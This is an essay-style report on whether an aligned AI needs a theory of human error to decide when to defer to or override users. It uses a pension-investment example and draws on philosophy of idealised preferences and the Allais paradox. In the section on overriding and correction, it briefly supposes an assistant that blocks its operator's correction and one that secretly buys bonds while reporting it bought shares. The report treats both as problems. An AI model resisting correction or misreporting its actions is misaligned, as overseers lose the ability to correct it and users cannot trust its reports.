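# Whether an aligned AI needs a theory of human error to know when to defer

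## What a theory of errors is and why deference seems to need one

In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want them to, a theory of errors explains when and why people are wrong about what they value, well enough to identify such errors in new cases. People sometimes give an AI system orders that conflict with what they care about. The system can follow the order, act on what it thinks they value, or do something in between. Some researchers think it cannot choose well without a theory of errors. Others think less would be enough, such as a fixed procedure for risky requests or a rough estimate of how often people make such errors.

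Take a woman who orders her AI assistant to put her whole pension, £200,000, into the shares of one company. The order is clear and lawful, and the money is hers. Several quite different states of mind could lie behind it:

- She believes something false. She has read that the government guarantees the company's shares, and it does not.
- She has planned badly. She knows that the shares could lose most of their value, and she knows that she means to live on the pension from next spring, but she has never put the two facts together.
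- She is acting on a value that she would disown if she thought about it. Her brother made a fortune on a single share and she wants to beat him. On a calmer day the motive would embarrass her.
- She likes risk. She knows the odds, has worked out how she would live if the money went, and prefers a small chance of being rich to a comfortable certainty. She would say the same in a year.

Only the taste for risk is clearly not an error, but the assistant receives the same sentence in every case. The causes can also occur together. A woman may wrongly believe in the guarantee and also like risk so much that she would buy the shares without it. Her order then does not depend on her mistake.

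### Terms

The woman's order is a stated preference, which is what a person says they want. A revealed preference is what a person's choices suggest they want, assuming the choices are rational. That assumption is often false. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) describes a shopper who picks up a can of anchovies because he believes it contains tuna. Anyone who took the choice at face value would conclude that he likes anchovies.

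Underlying values are harder to define. Sotala, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, complains that no satisfactory definition of human values exists and argues that the standard concept of preference cannot serve as one. In this report, a person's underlying values are what they value by whichever standard of correctness is in use. A standard of correctness is a test, and a preference counts as mistaken only if it fails that test. One familiar test is whether the preference would survive full information. The woman's wish to beat her brother might well pass, since she has no facts wrong, but fail a test of calm reflection. So whether she is mistaken can depend on the standard.

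An AI defers when it follows a person's stated preference, or leaves the decision to them, even when it would choose otherwise. It overrides the person when it acts against their stated preference for the sake of their underlying values.

### Between deferring and overriding

An assistant could also tell the woman that the government does not guarantee these shares, or ask her what she plans to live on next year. It could hold the order until tomorrow morning in case she changes her mind, or decline to help, which leaves her free to call a broker. To override her fully, the assistant would put the money into a spread of funds instead, or lock the account so that no broker can reach it.

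If she is not mistaken, some of these responses are much worse for her than others. Hearing a fact she already knew takes a few seconds. A day's delay could cost her a significant amount of money if the price rises overnight, and if she said "now", the delay is already a small override. Declining comes close to a veto if she has no other way to buy shares.

The responses also require different amounts of knowledge. The assistant can correct her belief about the guarantee if it knows about the guarantee and hardly anything about her, but to buy something else on her behalf, it needs to know what she would want if she were thinking clearly.

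*SIGMA* (2026), a paper on alignment from a "model spec" (a document that sets out how a model should behave), includes a sample principle that the model should point out any risks the person may not have considered and then respect their choice. The reason given is that substituting the model's own judgment on matters that are the person's to decide "usurps a choice". The principle makes an exception for genuinely harmful conduct. A risky investment of one's own money presumably falls outside the exception, so the assistant would mention the danger and then carry out the pension order, whichever state of mind produced the order.

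*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues for AI systems that actively support human flourishing. Its open questions include when such a system might resist a user's stated preferences for the sake of longer-term good. The paper distinguishes guidance that the user has authorised from goals that someone else imposes, which helps determine whether an assistant has permission to intervene. If the woman had told her assistant in January to stop her from doing anything foolish with her pension, she would have consented to an intervention in June, but the assistant would still have to work out whether this order was foolish.

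### Overriding a choice and resisting correction

An AI can refuse an order without resisting human control. Suppose the assistant declines to buy the shares, and the firm that runs it decides it is too cautious and changes its settings. If the assistant accepts the change, it has refused one instruction but remains correctable. If it blocks the change so that it can keep protecting her pension, it is resisting correction. Alignment researchers call a system's readiness to accept such correction corrigibility, and Laukkonen and colleagues count the ability of humans to override an AI among the core aims of existing safety work.

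A designer may allow an AI to override choices within a task but forbid it to resist correction. Pairing these rules makes sense because people can then correct the assistant if it has misjudged the woman. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that AI teammates should sometimes disobey, since most cooperative systems now follow instructions even when doing so may be counterproductive or unsafe. That argument supports letting an AI refuse a bad instruction, but not building one that resists shutdown.

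The separation is less clear in practice. If the assistant tells the woman it has bought the shares but secretly buys bonds, nobody knows there is anything to correct, so a designer who wants to keep the two apart has to require the assistant to disclose every override. Sometimes the user is also the person who does the correcting. The woman might respond to a refusal by switching off the assistant's caution and repeating the order, and somebody has to decide in advance whether she is entitled to do that.

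### The request for a theory, and a smoker

In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (LessWrong, 23 December 2025), the independent alignment researcher Roger Dearnaley asked for a "theory of errors". The post is about value learning, the proposal that an AI should find out what humans value and come to share it. He argued that the AI needs a definition of "human values" to do this, and that the definition would ideally also explain "when and why humans might meaningfully be wrong". For example, people might be wrong in conditions unlike those they evolved in, which he expects to become more common in a society with AI. He thinks evolutionary psychology can supply the theory.

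Identifying when people err and explaining why are separate demands on a theory of errors. Someone could learn from records that people who put all their money into one stock tend to regret it, and so know something about when people err but nothing about why. Knowing why would let an AI judge a kind of order that nobody has given before.

Dearnaley made the request while defining values, not while setting a rule for obedience. Later in his post, he imagines AIs asking whether to respect people's love of sugar and fat when it leads to diabetes and heart attacks, and he concedes that evolutionary psychology "doesn't really answer this question". A theory can identify a craving as an error without settling whether anyone should stop people from indulging it.

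De Font-Reaulx raises the same difficulty in a paper about how an AI could infer some of a person's values from their other values. The paper ends with the example of a person who wants to smoke only because they wrongly think that cigarettes will do them almost no harm. He asks whether an AI should help this person smoke, and leaves the question for engineers and philosophers to work on together.

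His formula shows where the mistake sits. He writes the value of an outcome *o* to a person as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is the value the person places on the outcome itself. Each Impact term is how much the outcome changes the expected value of some further outcome xᵢ, given the person's own beliefs about the probabilities. In an invented example, smoking is worth 10 in itself, illness is worth −100 and health 0. The smoker thinks the chance of illness is 10% with or without cigarettes, so the Impact term is zero and smoking is worth 10. If the true chance for a smoker is 40%, correcting that belief makes the Impact term −40 + 10 = −30, and smoking is worth −20. The two calculations use the same values for smoking, illness and health, and differ only in that probability.

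For most of the paper, de Font-Reaulx assumes an AI that aims to maximise its best estimate of V. Since V contains the person's own probabilities, such an AI would help the smoker to smoke. To do otherwise, it would have to replace those probabilities with better ones, and it would need some reason to think the person would accept the result as their own view.

The pension order partly fits the same formula. A false belief in the guarantee is a wrong probability. Bad planning leaves out an Impact term, the one for next year's rent. A taste for risk, which is not a mistake, can appear as a high value on the gamble itself. But the wish to beat her brother also appears as a number, like anything else she values, and nothing in the formula marks it as a wish she would disown. The AI needs a standard of correctness from outside the formula to recognize that.

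### The argument that an AI needs a theory

The case for a theory of errors runs as follows:

1. People are sometimes wrong about what they value.
2. An AI that always obeys carries those errors out.
3. An AI that overrides people without a way to tell error from disagreement puts its own values in place of theirs.
4. So an AI that is to avoid both faults needs some account of error.
5. That account must be a theory, able to sort new cases, and not merely a rule of procedure or an error rate.
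6. So the AI needs a theory of errors to know when to defer.

Laukkonen and colleagues make the general observation that individuals "routinely misjudge what will make them better off", though they give no figure. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites a more specific earlier finding by the same researchers, that inaccurate folk theories can shape students' educational preferences and that correcting the theories changes the preferences. This is good evidence that some stated preferences depend on false beliefs, but weaker evidence that people are wrong about their ends, since a student who changes preference after learning the facts may have had the same goal all along. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, consider a much broader doubt, raised by arguments that use the evolutionary origins of values to challenge them. If such an argument succeeded, nearly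 everybody could share the error, and an AI could not detect it by comparing one person with the rest.

In the pension case, an AI that obeys a mistaken order carries out the mistake unless something else stops the purchase. This is less of a problem if the AI informs the person first, because the information will correct some errors. The woman who believed in the guarantee may withdraw her order when she learns the truth, but the woman who wants to beat her brother probably will not.

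An AI can override a person by putting its own values in place of theirs, even if it never touches their money. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how real conversations with language models can disempower users, includes instructions for classifying what the AI wrote. Under those instructions, advising a user to take a certain job "because it pays more" counts as distorting the user's value judgment, unless the user has explicitly said that they put pay first. Otherwise, the AI has asserted a ranking that the user never endorsed. Telling the woman who likes risk "Don't buy the shares, because you need security" has the same form, since it presents a disagreement with her as a correction.

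The premise most open to doubt is that the account of error must be a theory. Suppose eight in ten people who give an order like the pension order come to regret it. An assistant that has only that figure cannot tell which people meant it, but it can still choose one policy for everyone, and that may be good enough. The principle in *SIGMA* already relies on a judgment of this kind, since it describes withholding help on the assumption that a person cannot handle it as "usually mistaken". This is a claim about how often the paternalist is wrong, and it does not require explaining any particular person's mistake.

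An assistant following a procedural rule would need even less. It might state the main risk, wait a day, and then comply, without any view of the woman's motives. But whoever wrote the rule would need some view of people's mistakes, because a day's wait helps against haste but not against a false belief that nobody corrects. That view can be narrow. The constraint that *Constructive Alignment* places on AI systems covers only factual errors in the beliefs that shape people's preferences, and requires that those errors not grow, on average, over time. A system that met this constraint would have to avoid reinforcing the woman's belief in the guarantee, but would not need to consider her brother.

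The alignment researcher Paul Christiano states the opposite view most bluntly in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He considers an AI that infers what people want by watching them, then tries to achieve it better than they could. A perfectly accurate model of human behaviour would only let the AI imitate people, mistakes included. To do better, it needs a model of which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, so "the error model isn't an afterthought". Christiano doubts that such a model is any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour.

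Christiano grants that simple error models have been good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but expects them to fail for designing a city or running a company. The pension order is closer to the driving case, because the woman has made one request about one sum of money and the assistant can ask her a question before it acts. An AI that designs a city makes thousands of choices on which nobody has stated a preference, so a rule to warn people and then do as they say would not settle most of them.

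## Choosing the standard by which a preference counts as mistaken

Two people could know everything about the woman with the pension, including her envy of her brother, and still disagree about whether her order is a mistake. Watching her for longer would not settle the argument, because they disagree about what counts as a mistake. They would first need to agree on a standard of correctness.

Philosophers and alignment researchers have mainly proposed four: whether a person's preferences fit together, what she would want with full information, what she would want after a longer process of growth and reflection, and moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks of them. (A few writers look to biological function instead, and count a craving as mistaken when it no longer does what it evolved to do.)

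### Internal coherence

The least demanding standard compares a person's preferences only with each other. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) describes a traveller who prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. She pays to swap her ticket at each step, and ends up with the ticket she started with and less money. We can see that something has gone wrong without having a view about which city is best.

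By this standard, the pension order is a mistake if it came from bad planning, because the purchase clashes with her plan to live on the money. It is not a mistake if it came from a false belief in the government guarantee, because the order fits her other aims given what she believes. The same is true if it came from a taste for risk. The case is harder to judge if she wanted to beat her brother. She would disown that wish on a calmer day, so the verdict depends on whether the standard counts her preferences about her own wishes.

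Even a clear case of incoherence doesn't show which preference is mistaken. The bad planner could resolve hers by keeping her pension safe, or by buying the shares and going back to work in the spring. Carlsmith raises this problem about motives that people disown. He imagines a woman who feels a sadistic desire for a co-worker to fail and wishes she didn't. Most people would side with the wish, but both are her desires, and he sees no obvious reason why a desire about desires should take priority.

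A person's preferences can be consistent and still be terrible or pointless. Carlsmith mentions agents who consistently aim to cause suffering, or to eat bricks. Most writers therefore want a standard by which a preference can be mistaken even if it doesn't conflict with the person's other preferences.

### What she would want with full information

Full-information accounts hold that what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and what each option would be like to live through. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the idea from John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick to Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) and Peter Railton's *Facts and Values* (1986). Sidgwick wanted the person to have "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual". Sobel gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry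 her high school sweetheart but would not benefit from it because, unknown to her, they are incompatible.

Railton's version treats the informed self as an adviser. Suppose the pension woman knew every relevant fact. She would have no use for a financial adviser, since she would already know anything an adviser could tell her. If her actual self ought simply to copy what the informed woman wants, then her actual self has no use for an adviser either, which is absurd. So Railton looks at what the informed woman would want her actual, ignorant self to want, which is probably to get some advice.

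If the standard is what a person would choose given a perfect forecast, an order based on a false belief in the guarantee counts as a mistake. An order based on bad planning probably does too. The planner already has the facts, but she has never pictured next spring without an income, and a perfect forecast would include that picture. A taste for risk does not make the order a mistake under this standard.

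Whether the woman's wish to beat her brother counts as mistaken depends on which facts she learns. Facts about the company would not change her rivalry with him, but facts about herself might. In another of Carlsmith's cases, a woman feels passionately about a cause but would drop it if she learned that she only wanted to impress a friend. If the woman with the pension has been telling herself that she is investing for growth, learning what drives her could have the same effect. If she already knows and still wants to win, more information will not change that.

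The word "full" is also a problem, because all the facts would include next year's share price. If the price will triple, an informed self would advise the purchase, so even an order based on the imaginary guarantee would count as correct. The woman who likes risk would be mistaken if the price will collapse, even though she judged the odds perfectly. Neither she nor an AI can know next year's price, so to judge orders when people give them, the AI's designers would have to restrict the information to what somebody could know at that time, such as the odds and how each result would feel.

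### Whether anyone could be fully informed

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, examined the common idea behind it, that we could evaluate our options if we had enough information about all of them at once. Loeb (1995) also criticized the approach. Sobel later wrote that these critics could not see how anyone would get a perfect forecast of every life open to her.

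His example is a first kiss. Someone who has experienced many possible first kisses can no longer experience the next one as a person who has never kissed anybody would. Likewise, to compare a secure retirement with ruin, the pension woman would have to experience both, but once she has lived through ruin, she cannot feel the ease of someone who has never worried about the rent. Wiping her memory between the two lives would restore that ease, but then she could not remember both to compare them.

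Sobel also argued, in a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, that the limits the theory removes play a fundamental part in how we value things. People care about a nest egg partly because they cannot see the future. It is not obvious that a being without such limits would care about one at all, or that its indifference should matter to the woman.

In 2009 Sobel still thought that informed-desire accounts were the most plausible accounts of well-being available, though he granted that serious criticisms remained. The objection also loses some of its force when the question is when to defer, because it is strongest against a comparison of all possible lives. An assistant handling a pension order has to compare only two or three courses of action over a few years. Sometimes the missing information fits in one sentence, and the woman does not need a perfect forecast to learn that there is no guarantee.

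### Why correct her desires at all

The philosopher David Enoch raised a different difficulty in *Why Idealize?* (2005). It makes sense to charge a watch's battery before relying on the watch, because the time does not depend on the watch and a charged watch keeps time more accurately. But if the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right, and there would be no reason to charge the battery.

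Full-information theorists usually hold that a person's desires make things good for her. Enoch asks why they then appeal to the desires she would have with full information. Her current desires should be enough if desires settle what is good for her. If they need correction, there seems to be some independent fact about her good that they fail to match, and these theorists deny that there is one. Enoch thinks they add the information only because actual desires give implausible answers, which he considers ad hoc. He concedes that theorists who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value have a better defence.

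Sobel replies with the example of an ice-cream test. To find out which flavour someone likes best, a tester might have her rinse her mouth between samples and vary the order, so that a trace of toothpaste does not always spoil the same flavour. The tester needs no opinion about which flavour she ought to prefer, but the procedure does aim at a fact that exists beforehand, namely what each flavour would be like for her to eat. Sobel argues that information about an option works in the same way. A desire that depends on a false picture of an option is in a sense not a desire for the option as it really is. The woman in the pension example, for instance, wants guaranteed shares, which nobody sells.

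Enoch was not persuaded and answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, but Sobel's reply seems good enough to justify correcting the woman's belief in the guarantee.

Sobel wants to inform her so that she has an accurate view of the option, and he accepts that this reason does not justify changes that cannot promise such a view. Making her calmer or less envious would not obviously show her what the shares are like. If envy makes her imagine that beating her brother would please her for years when it would please her for a weekend, accuracy is enough to count the order as a mistake. If her forecast is right and she would merely be ashamed of her motive, calling the order a mistake requires some other reason.

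### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) offers such a reason. In it, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, proposes a goal for an extremely powerful AI. He starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the choice of box A Fred's decision. Fred's volition, or what he may be said to want despite that choice, is box B.

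The proposal extends this idea from one missing fact to everything people do not know, have not thought through or have not yet become. The AI would work out what humankind would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were closer to who they wish to be. It would act where these extrapolated wishes converge and agree. Agreement depends on how strongly people hold a wish as well as how many hold it, so a firm wish of 10% of humanity could cancel a weak and confused wish of 60%.

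A decision about one woman's pension doesn't require humanity to agree, but the individual part of the standard still applies to her. If she knew more, she would stop believing in the guarantee, and if she thought faster, she would see how the shares could affect her ability to pay next year's rent.

The wish to beat her brother resembles another of Yudkowsky's examples, in which Fred decides to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and someone has to stop him, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by the plan if he felt less of it. Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. By the same reasoning, the order to buy the shares is not part of the woman's volition, provided she really wishes to be less envious.

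Her taste for risk might survive, fade after many years in the company of careful people, or grow in the company of gamblers. Yudkowsky uses the word "spread" for cases where an extrapolation could go several ways, and "muddle" for cases where a person contradicts herself, like someone who would refuse a banana if she got one and complain if she did not. A third measure, "distance", is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. At a short distance she would readily agree with the wish, at a medium distance it would seem obvious to her only after a long education, and at a long distance she would find it incomprehensible.

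Yudkowsky uses distance to say when one person may act on another's behalf. He writes that in everyday life, a helpful human should not extrapolate a friend's volition past the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. Under this rule, a helper could act on the missing guarantee, which is a short-distance matter, but not on the woman's envy if she defended the purchase.

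Yudkowsky does not think the rule carries over to powerful machines. Suppose Fred owns a genie, which explains that his wish is deadly. Fred tells it to stop arguing and follow orders, and it does. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between granting that wish and shooting Fred.

He suggests that distance and spread should weaken the case for an AI doing something positive much faster than the case for it stopping something. By analogy, an assistant would need less confidence to hold the pension order than to buy a mix of funds in its place. When spread and muddle grow too large, the AI should leave the matter pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down in a controlled way, rather than guess.

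### Different procedures, different answers

Yudkowsky acknowledges that calling a process an extrapolation of someone's volition does not make it one. Carlsmith turns this into a general objection to the view, once his own best guess, that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealised version of her would value.

Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and concludes that it would resemble a galaxy-sized mind more than a well-read human. This being shows him its ideal world, full of light bouncing between tiny machines, and tells him that it is "kind of like happiness", though probably not conscious. The actual Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies, but by hypothesis he would prefer the machines if he went through the procedure that produced the being. He cannot tell whether the being has seen something precious or has gone wrong, and he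 doubts that the procedure supplies an answer.

A novel could contain no falsehoods and still regularly turn its readers into egoists. An altruist who learned that it would do the same to her would regard it as brainwashing before reading it and as an insight afterwards. Someone has to decide whether full information includes reading the novel.

Carlsmith considers several ways to make that decision and finds trouble with all of them:

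- The facts alone do not determine a procedure. They do not explain why a person's judgment in a cool hour should outrank her judgment in a hot one, or how much weight a simple principle deserves against a strong intuition.
- A person's present views about how to reflect may conflict. They would also escape criticism themselves, though people often do come to doubt the way they have been thinking.
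- The views she would hold after idealisation lead in a circle. A good enough brainwasher could produce someone who sincerely approves of the brainwashing.

A woman deciding what to do with her pension could spend a month with a cautious sister and then a month with her brother's trading friends, or the other way round. She would hear the same facts either way, but the order might change the view she settles on. An assistant that chose which facts to show her first could therefore partly determine her answer. Her gratitude afterwards would not prove that it had been right to intervene, since a manipulative assistant could earn that too.

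One reply is that all reasonable procedures may converge. Carlsmith grants that this would be convenient but doesn't claim to know whether they do. Another reply is to tolerate some disagreement between procedures. Torturing cats would still be a mistake for Carlsmith, because none of his remotely plausible idealised selves wants to do it. This second reply is useful for deciding when to defer. An order that depends on an imaginary guarantee would count as mistaken under almost any procedure that corrects false beliefs, while procedures would probably give different results in the case of the brother.

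Carlsmith ends up treating his idealised selves as advisers whose advice he may reject, and he thinks that people partly create their values by choosing. One reader agreed with much of this and added that people with firm convictions have more to lose from entrusting them to a poorly understood process of reflection. If Carlsmith and this reader are right, an AI that overrides the woman in a case like the brother's is making a choice that was hers to make, and it can't justify doing so by claiming to have discovered what she really values.

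### Moral facts and moral error

All the standards so far start from the woman's own attitudes. Moral realists believe that some moral facts hold regardless of anyone's attitudes, and by that standard she could be informed, coherent and calm, and still be wrong. Suppose she has promised half the pension to a son who depends on her. Even if her taste for risk is settled, it could still be wrong for her to gamble with his half.

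The philosopher William MacAskill applies this idea to whole societies. He defines moral error as an outcome in which "most future beings endorse the civilisation that they inhabit", but an enormous amount of value is lost because those beings want the wrong things. He imagines a future full of machines that feel constant bliss and have no autonomy or growth. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters could consider this future very good, while someone who also values autonomy and growth would think it had lost most of the value that was possible. If the inhabitants are content, we cannot tell from their complaints which view is right.

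MacAskill's definition does not require moral realism. He describes a simple alternative, in which a future contains moral error if you would regard it as a great loss after enough reflection in ideal conditions. This still leaves open which conditions are ideal. Realism makes the errors harder to find, however. One commenter guessed that a century of reflection might be 90% likely to avoid massive errors if morality depends on our attitudes, and 40% likely if it does not. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has data on this.

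Moral facts are an awkward standard for judging whether people are mistaken about what they value. If the woman gambles away her son's half, she does wrong, but she may know exactly what she values. An AI that stopped her would be protecting her son, which could well be justified for the same reasons that justify stopping someone from breaking any other promise. The AI would not need a theory of how people misjudge their own values to do this.

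### Whether she discovers her values or changes them

Suppose the woman buys the shares and says a year later, "I never really wanted that." People often say that they thought they wanted something and then found it disappointing, or that they had been following a social script. To the alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell, such remarks suggest that people have beliefs about their own values, and that these beliefs can be false and can change with evidence. The evidence is reward, meaning roughly the pleasant and unpleasant signals that the brain produces in response to experience.

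They illustrate the process with escamoles, a dish of ant larvae. A man tastes it, enjoys it and concludes that he values it. Then he learns what it is, feels disgusted and lowers his estimate of how much he values it. Later he reflects that he has a built-in aversion to putting insects in his mouth, so he would have felt disgusted whatever he valued. He raises his estimate part of the way back. Similarly, someone who sees a wet pavement becomes less sure that it rained after learning that the sprinkler was on.

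A commenter rejected the whole description. He argued that someone who tries a thing and dislikes it has learned about the thing, and that someone who outgrows a teenage ideal has changed, as wine does when it matures, rather than become who they always were.

The case for deference depends heavily on whether the woman discovered her values over the year or changed them. If she discovered them, the order was already mistaken when she gave it, and an AI that blocked it would have served values she had at the time. If her values changed, the order was right for her when she gave it, and an AI that blocked it would have sided with her future self against the woman giving the instructions. Her later account is weak evidence either way, because people speak loosely about whether they discovered their values or changed them. Experiments in which people revise their choices face the same ambiguity.

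Wentworth and Lorell claim only that people reason as though they had real values to learn about. They leave open when such values exist. They compare values to a computer-generated apple on a television screen. The apple exists only on the screen, yet a viewer can make true and false predictions about it.

If half the screen suddenly turned blue, the viewer would blame the television rather than conclude that the apple had changed. In the same way, the argument goes, someone who has an odd run of feelings can distrust them without changing her view of her values. Another commenter objected that both readings fit what the viewer sees. With no real apple to check, someone who blames the television cannot disprove the claim that the apple changed. People disagree in this way about a machine that would give them wonderful experiences for life. Some find the idea horrifying, while others would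 enter if they could forget having done so. The reply was that evidence may indeed fail to settle such a case, and that the two sides may have started with different assumptions.

That is a large concession, because it means that for some preferences an AI could know everything observable about a person and still be unable to tell whether she is mistaken. It doesn't affect the simplest case. Even the commenter who prefers to talk of change would agree that the woman with the pension learns something about the shares when she finds out that there is no guarantee.

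### The believer and the God who does not exist

Some preferences depend so completely on a false belief that it is unclear what would remain of them without that belief. The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong considers a religious believer who aches to be in heaven singing the praise of God. Armstrong assumes for the example that there is no God, and asks how an outsider should treat this preference.

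Rather than discard the religious preference entirely, Armstrong breaks it into simpler preferences that the believer probably has: to be humble, to feel ecstasy, to be near something holy and to express gratitude. Humility and ecstasy do not depend on God's existence, so he would keep them. If the believer feels gratitude only towards God, Armstrong would delete it as an error. If the believer is grateful in general to those who shaped him, such as parents and teachers, then gratitude to God is a misdirected case of a good general preference, which Armstrong would keep. Holiness is vaguer, and he would split it further, into things like ritual and a feeling of transcendence.

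The believer has also overlooked how much he would have to change. Nobody alive could enjoy singing praise for more than a few hours. To enjoy it for ever, he would have to lose most of what makes him himself, including his sense of humour and his favourite films. Armstrong regards the failure to notice this change as the main mistake in the preference. He finds a milder mistake in his own wish for a world where people spontaneously help each other, because he had assumed that spontaneous help would work as efficiently as markets do. If he kept the wish knowing that such help is less efficient, it would no longer be mistaken in this sense.

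The method works well for the pension order. The wish for guaranteed shares probably breaks down into a wish for safety, a wish for growth and perhaps some trust in a familiar company. If the shares aren't guaranteed, the wish for safety remains and is a reason not to buy them.

The difficulty is that an outsider is the one breaking the preference into components. The believer might insist that he wants God, and that humility and ecstasy without God are worth nothing to him. No list of component preferences shows that he is wrong. He has also heard the arguments against his belief and rejected them, so the matter is closed under Yudkowsky's rule for friends. An AI could suggest the decomposition to him. To act on the decomposition against his wishes, the AI would need to be confident both that God does not exist and that it had divided up the preference as he would.

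### What an AI would have to know

Under the coherence standard, an AI would need to know the woman's aims and beliefs well enough to notice when they conflict. It could learn most of this by asking her, and it would not need to know whether the guarantee is real. It would then have to ask her which aim to give up, because the standard does not determine that.

The full-information standard requires much more of the AI, which would need the facts about the shares and a prediction of how knowing them would affect what she wants. If a missing fact is quick to explain, the AI can skip the prediction by telling her and seeing what she says. It cannot give her the experience of being 70 and broke, so it would have to estimate her reaction from her past or from people like her.

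To extrapolate her volition, the AI would have to predict how she would change over many years, partly through the people around her, and which of those changes she would welcome. It would also have to estimate the distance and spread of its answer. Nobody could check the result directly, because the woman it describes will never exist. If Carlsmith is right, no amount of data about her could determine which procedure the AI should use, so she or its designers would have to choose one.

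If independent moral facts are the standard, the AI needs to know ethics. With a complete model of the woman's mind, it would know what she wants and how she came to want it, but not whether she ought to want it.

An assistant can sometimes act well without choosing among these standards. If it tells the woman that the government does not guarantee the shares and she withdraws the order, it doesn't need to decide whether she was incoherent, uninformed or falling short of what her better self would want. But if she replies that she knows, and that she wants to beat her brother, the assistant cannot call her mistaken without relying on one of the standards, which she may not accept.

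## Finding evidence that a particular preference is mistaken

Even after designers have chosen a standard of correctness, their AI needs evidence that a particular preference fails to meet it. Economists and psychologists have mostly gathered such evidence in two ways.

The first method is to show people a conflict between their own choices, or between a choice and a principle they accept, and let them correct it. This relies on the coherence standard. It also relies slightly on the full-information standard, because people reconsider only after learning what their choices imply.

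The second way to find evidence that a preference is mistaken is to compare the choices one person makes in different circumstances and discard any that the circumstances seem to have distorted. Discarding choices, unlike comparing them, requires a standard of correctness, and the natural standard is what the person would choose with full information.

### The Allais choices

In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that many people make in a way that breaks a standard rule of rational choice. *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* gives the prizes in dollars. The first choice is between:

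- $1 million for certain
- a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing

The second choice is between:

- an 11% chance of $1 million, and otherwise nothing
- a 10% chance of $5 million, and otherwise nothing

People generally take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. A 1% risk of ending up with nothing looks frightening when the alternative is a certain million, but a 10% chance of winning looks much the same as an 11% chance, so people go for the larger prize.

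To see the conflict, imagine that a ticket numbered from 1 to 100 determines the prize:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer option | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| First choice, riskier option | nothing | $5m | $1m |
| Second choice, safer option | $1m | $1m | nothing |
| Second choice, riskier option | nothing | $5m | nothing |

Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option a person takes. If she ignores those tickets, the two choices are identical, so she should take the safe option both times or the risky option both times.

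The rule behind this reasoning is called independence. If someone prefers one lottery to another, she should still prefer it after both have been mixed, in the same proportions, with the same third lottery. Independence is one of the axioms, or basic rules, of expected utility theory, in which a person multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. Writing u for the value of a prize in millions, a person who takes the certain million must have

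u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0), so 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0)

If she then takes the chance of $5 million, she must also have

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0), so 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1)

No values of u satisfy both, however much or little she likes risk.

Allais thought that a very prudent person could reasonably choose according to the common pattern, and that a theory of rationality which ruled it out was a bad one. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, argues from the historical record that Allais was making a claim about the "rational man" rather than the "real man". Many later researchers instead treated the pattern as an error, or at least as a fact about how people fall short of the theory.

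The statistician Leonard Savage defended expected utility theory, but when he first met Allais's problem, he made the pair of choices that violates it. After thinking it over, he changed one of them and wrote that he had "corrected an error". So Savage and Allais could agree on every fact about the lotteries, and on what Savage had first chosen, and still disagree about whether that first choice was a mistake.

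### Arguing with people who broke the axiom

Savage was defending his own theory, so his change of mind is weak evidence about anyone else. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would change their minds as he had. In their first experiment, as Mongin describes it, 29 people chose between Allais's options and then read an argument for choosing differently. Those who had broken the axiom read an argument like Savage's, and those who had respected it read one like Allais's. When they chose again, 17 of the 29 made the choices that Allais defended.

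If most of them had overlooked the shared tickets, an explanation should have changed their minds. The sample was small and the prizes were imaginary, but the finding held up later among 147 people choosing for real money. About 41% of them broke the axiom before reading an argument and about 41% did afterwards, because about as many people moved towards the axiom as moved away from it.

Slovic and Tversky ran a second experiment, in which 39 people rated the arguments on a numerical scale before making their choices. The ratings tended to favour Allais, but the choices clearly fitted expected utility. Whether these people seemed to accept the axiom therefore depended on whether one looked at their ratings or their choices. According to Mongin, Slovic and Tversky could not reconcile the two experiments and drew no overall conclusion.

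Slovic and Tversky designed their study partly in response to an earlier one by Kenneth MacCrimmon, who gave business people written arguments on both sides and then interviewed them. His subjects moved towards the axiom during the interviews. But people may take an experimenter's explanation of an axiom as advice, so they replaced the interview with another round of choices. An AI assistant has the same problem. If it tells the woman with the pension that her order "conflicts" with her plans, she may withdraw the order to please the assistant, or because she assumes it knows better.

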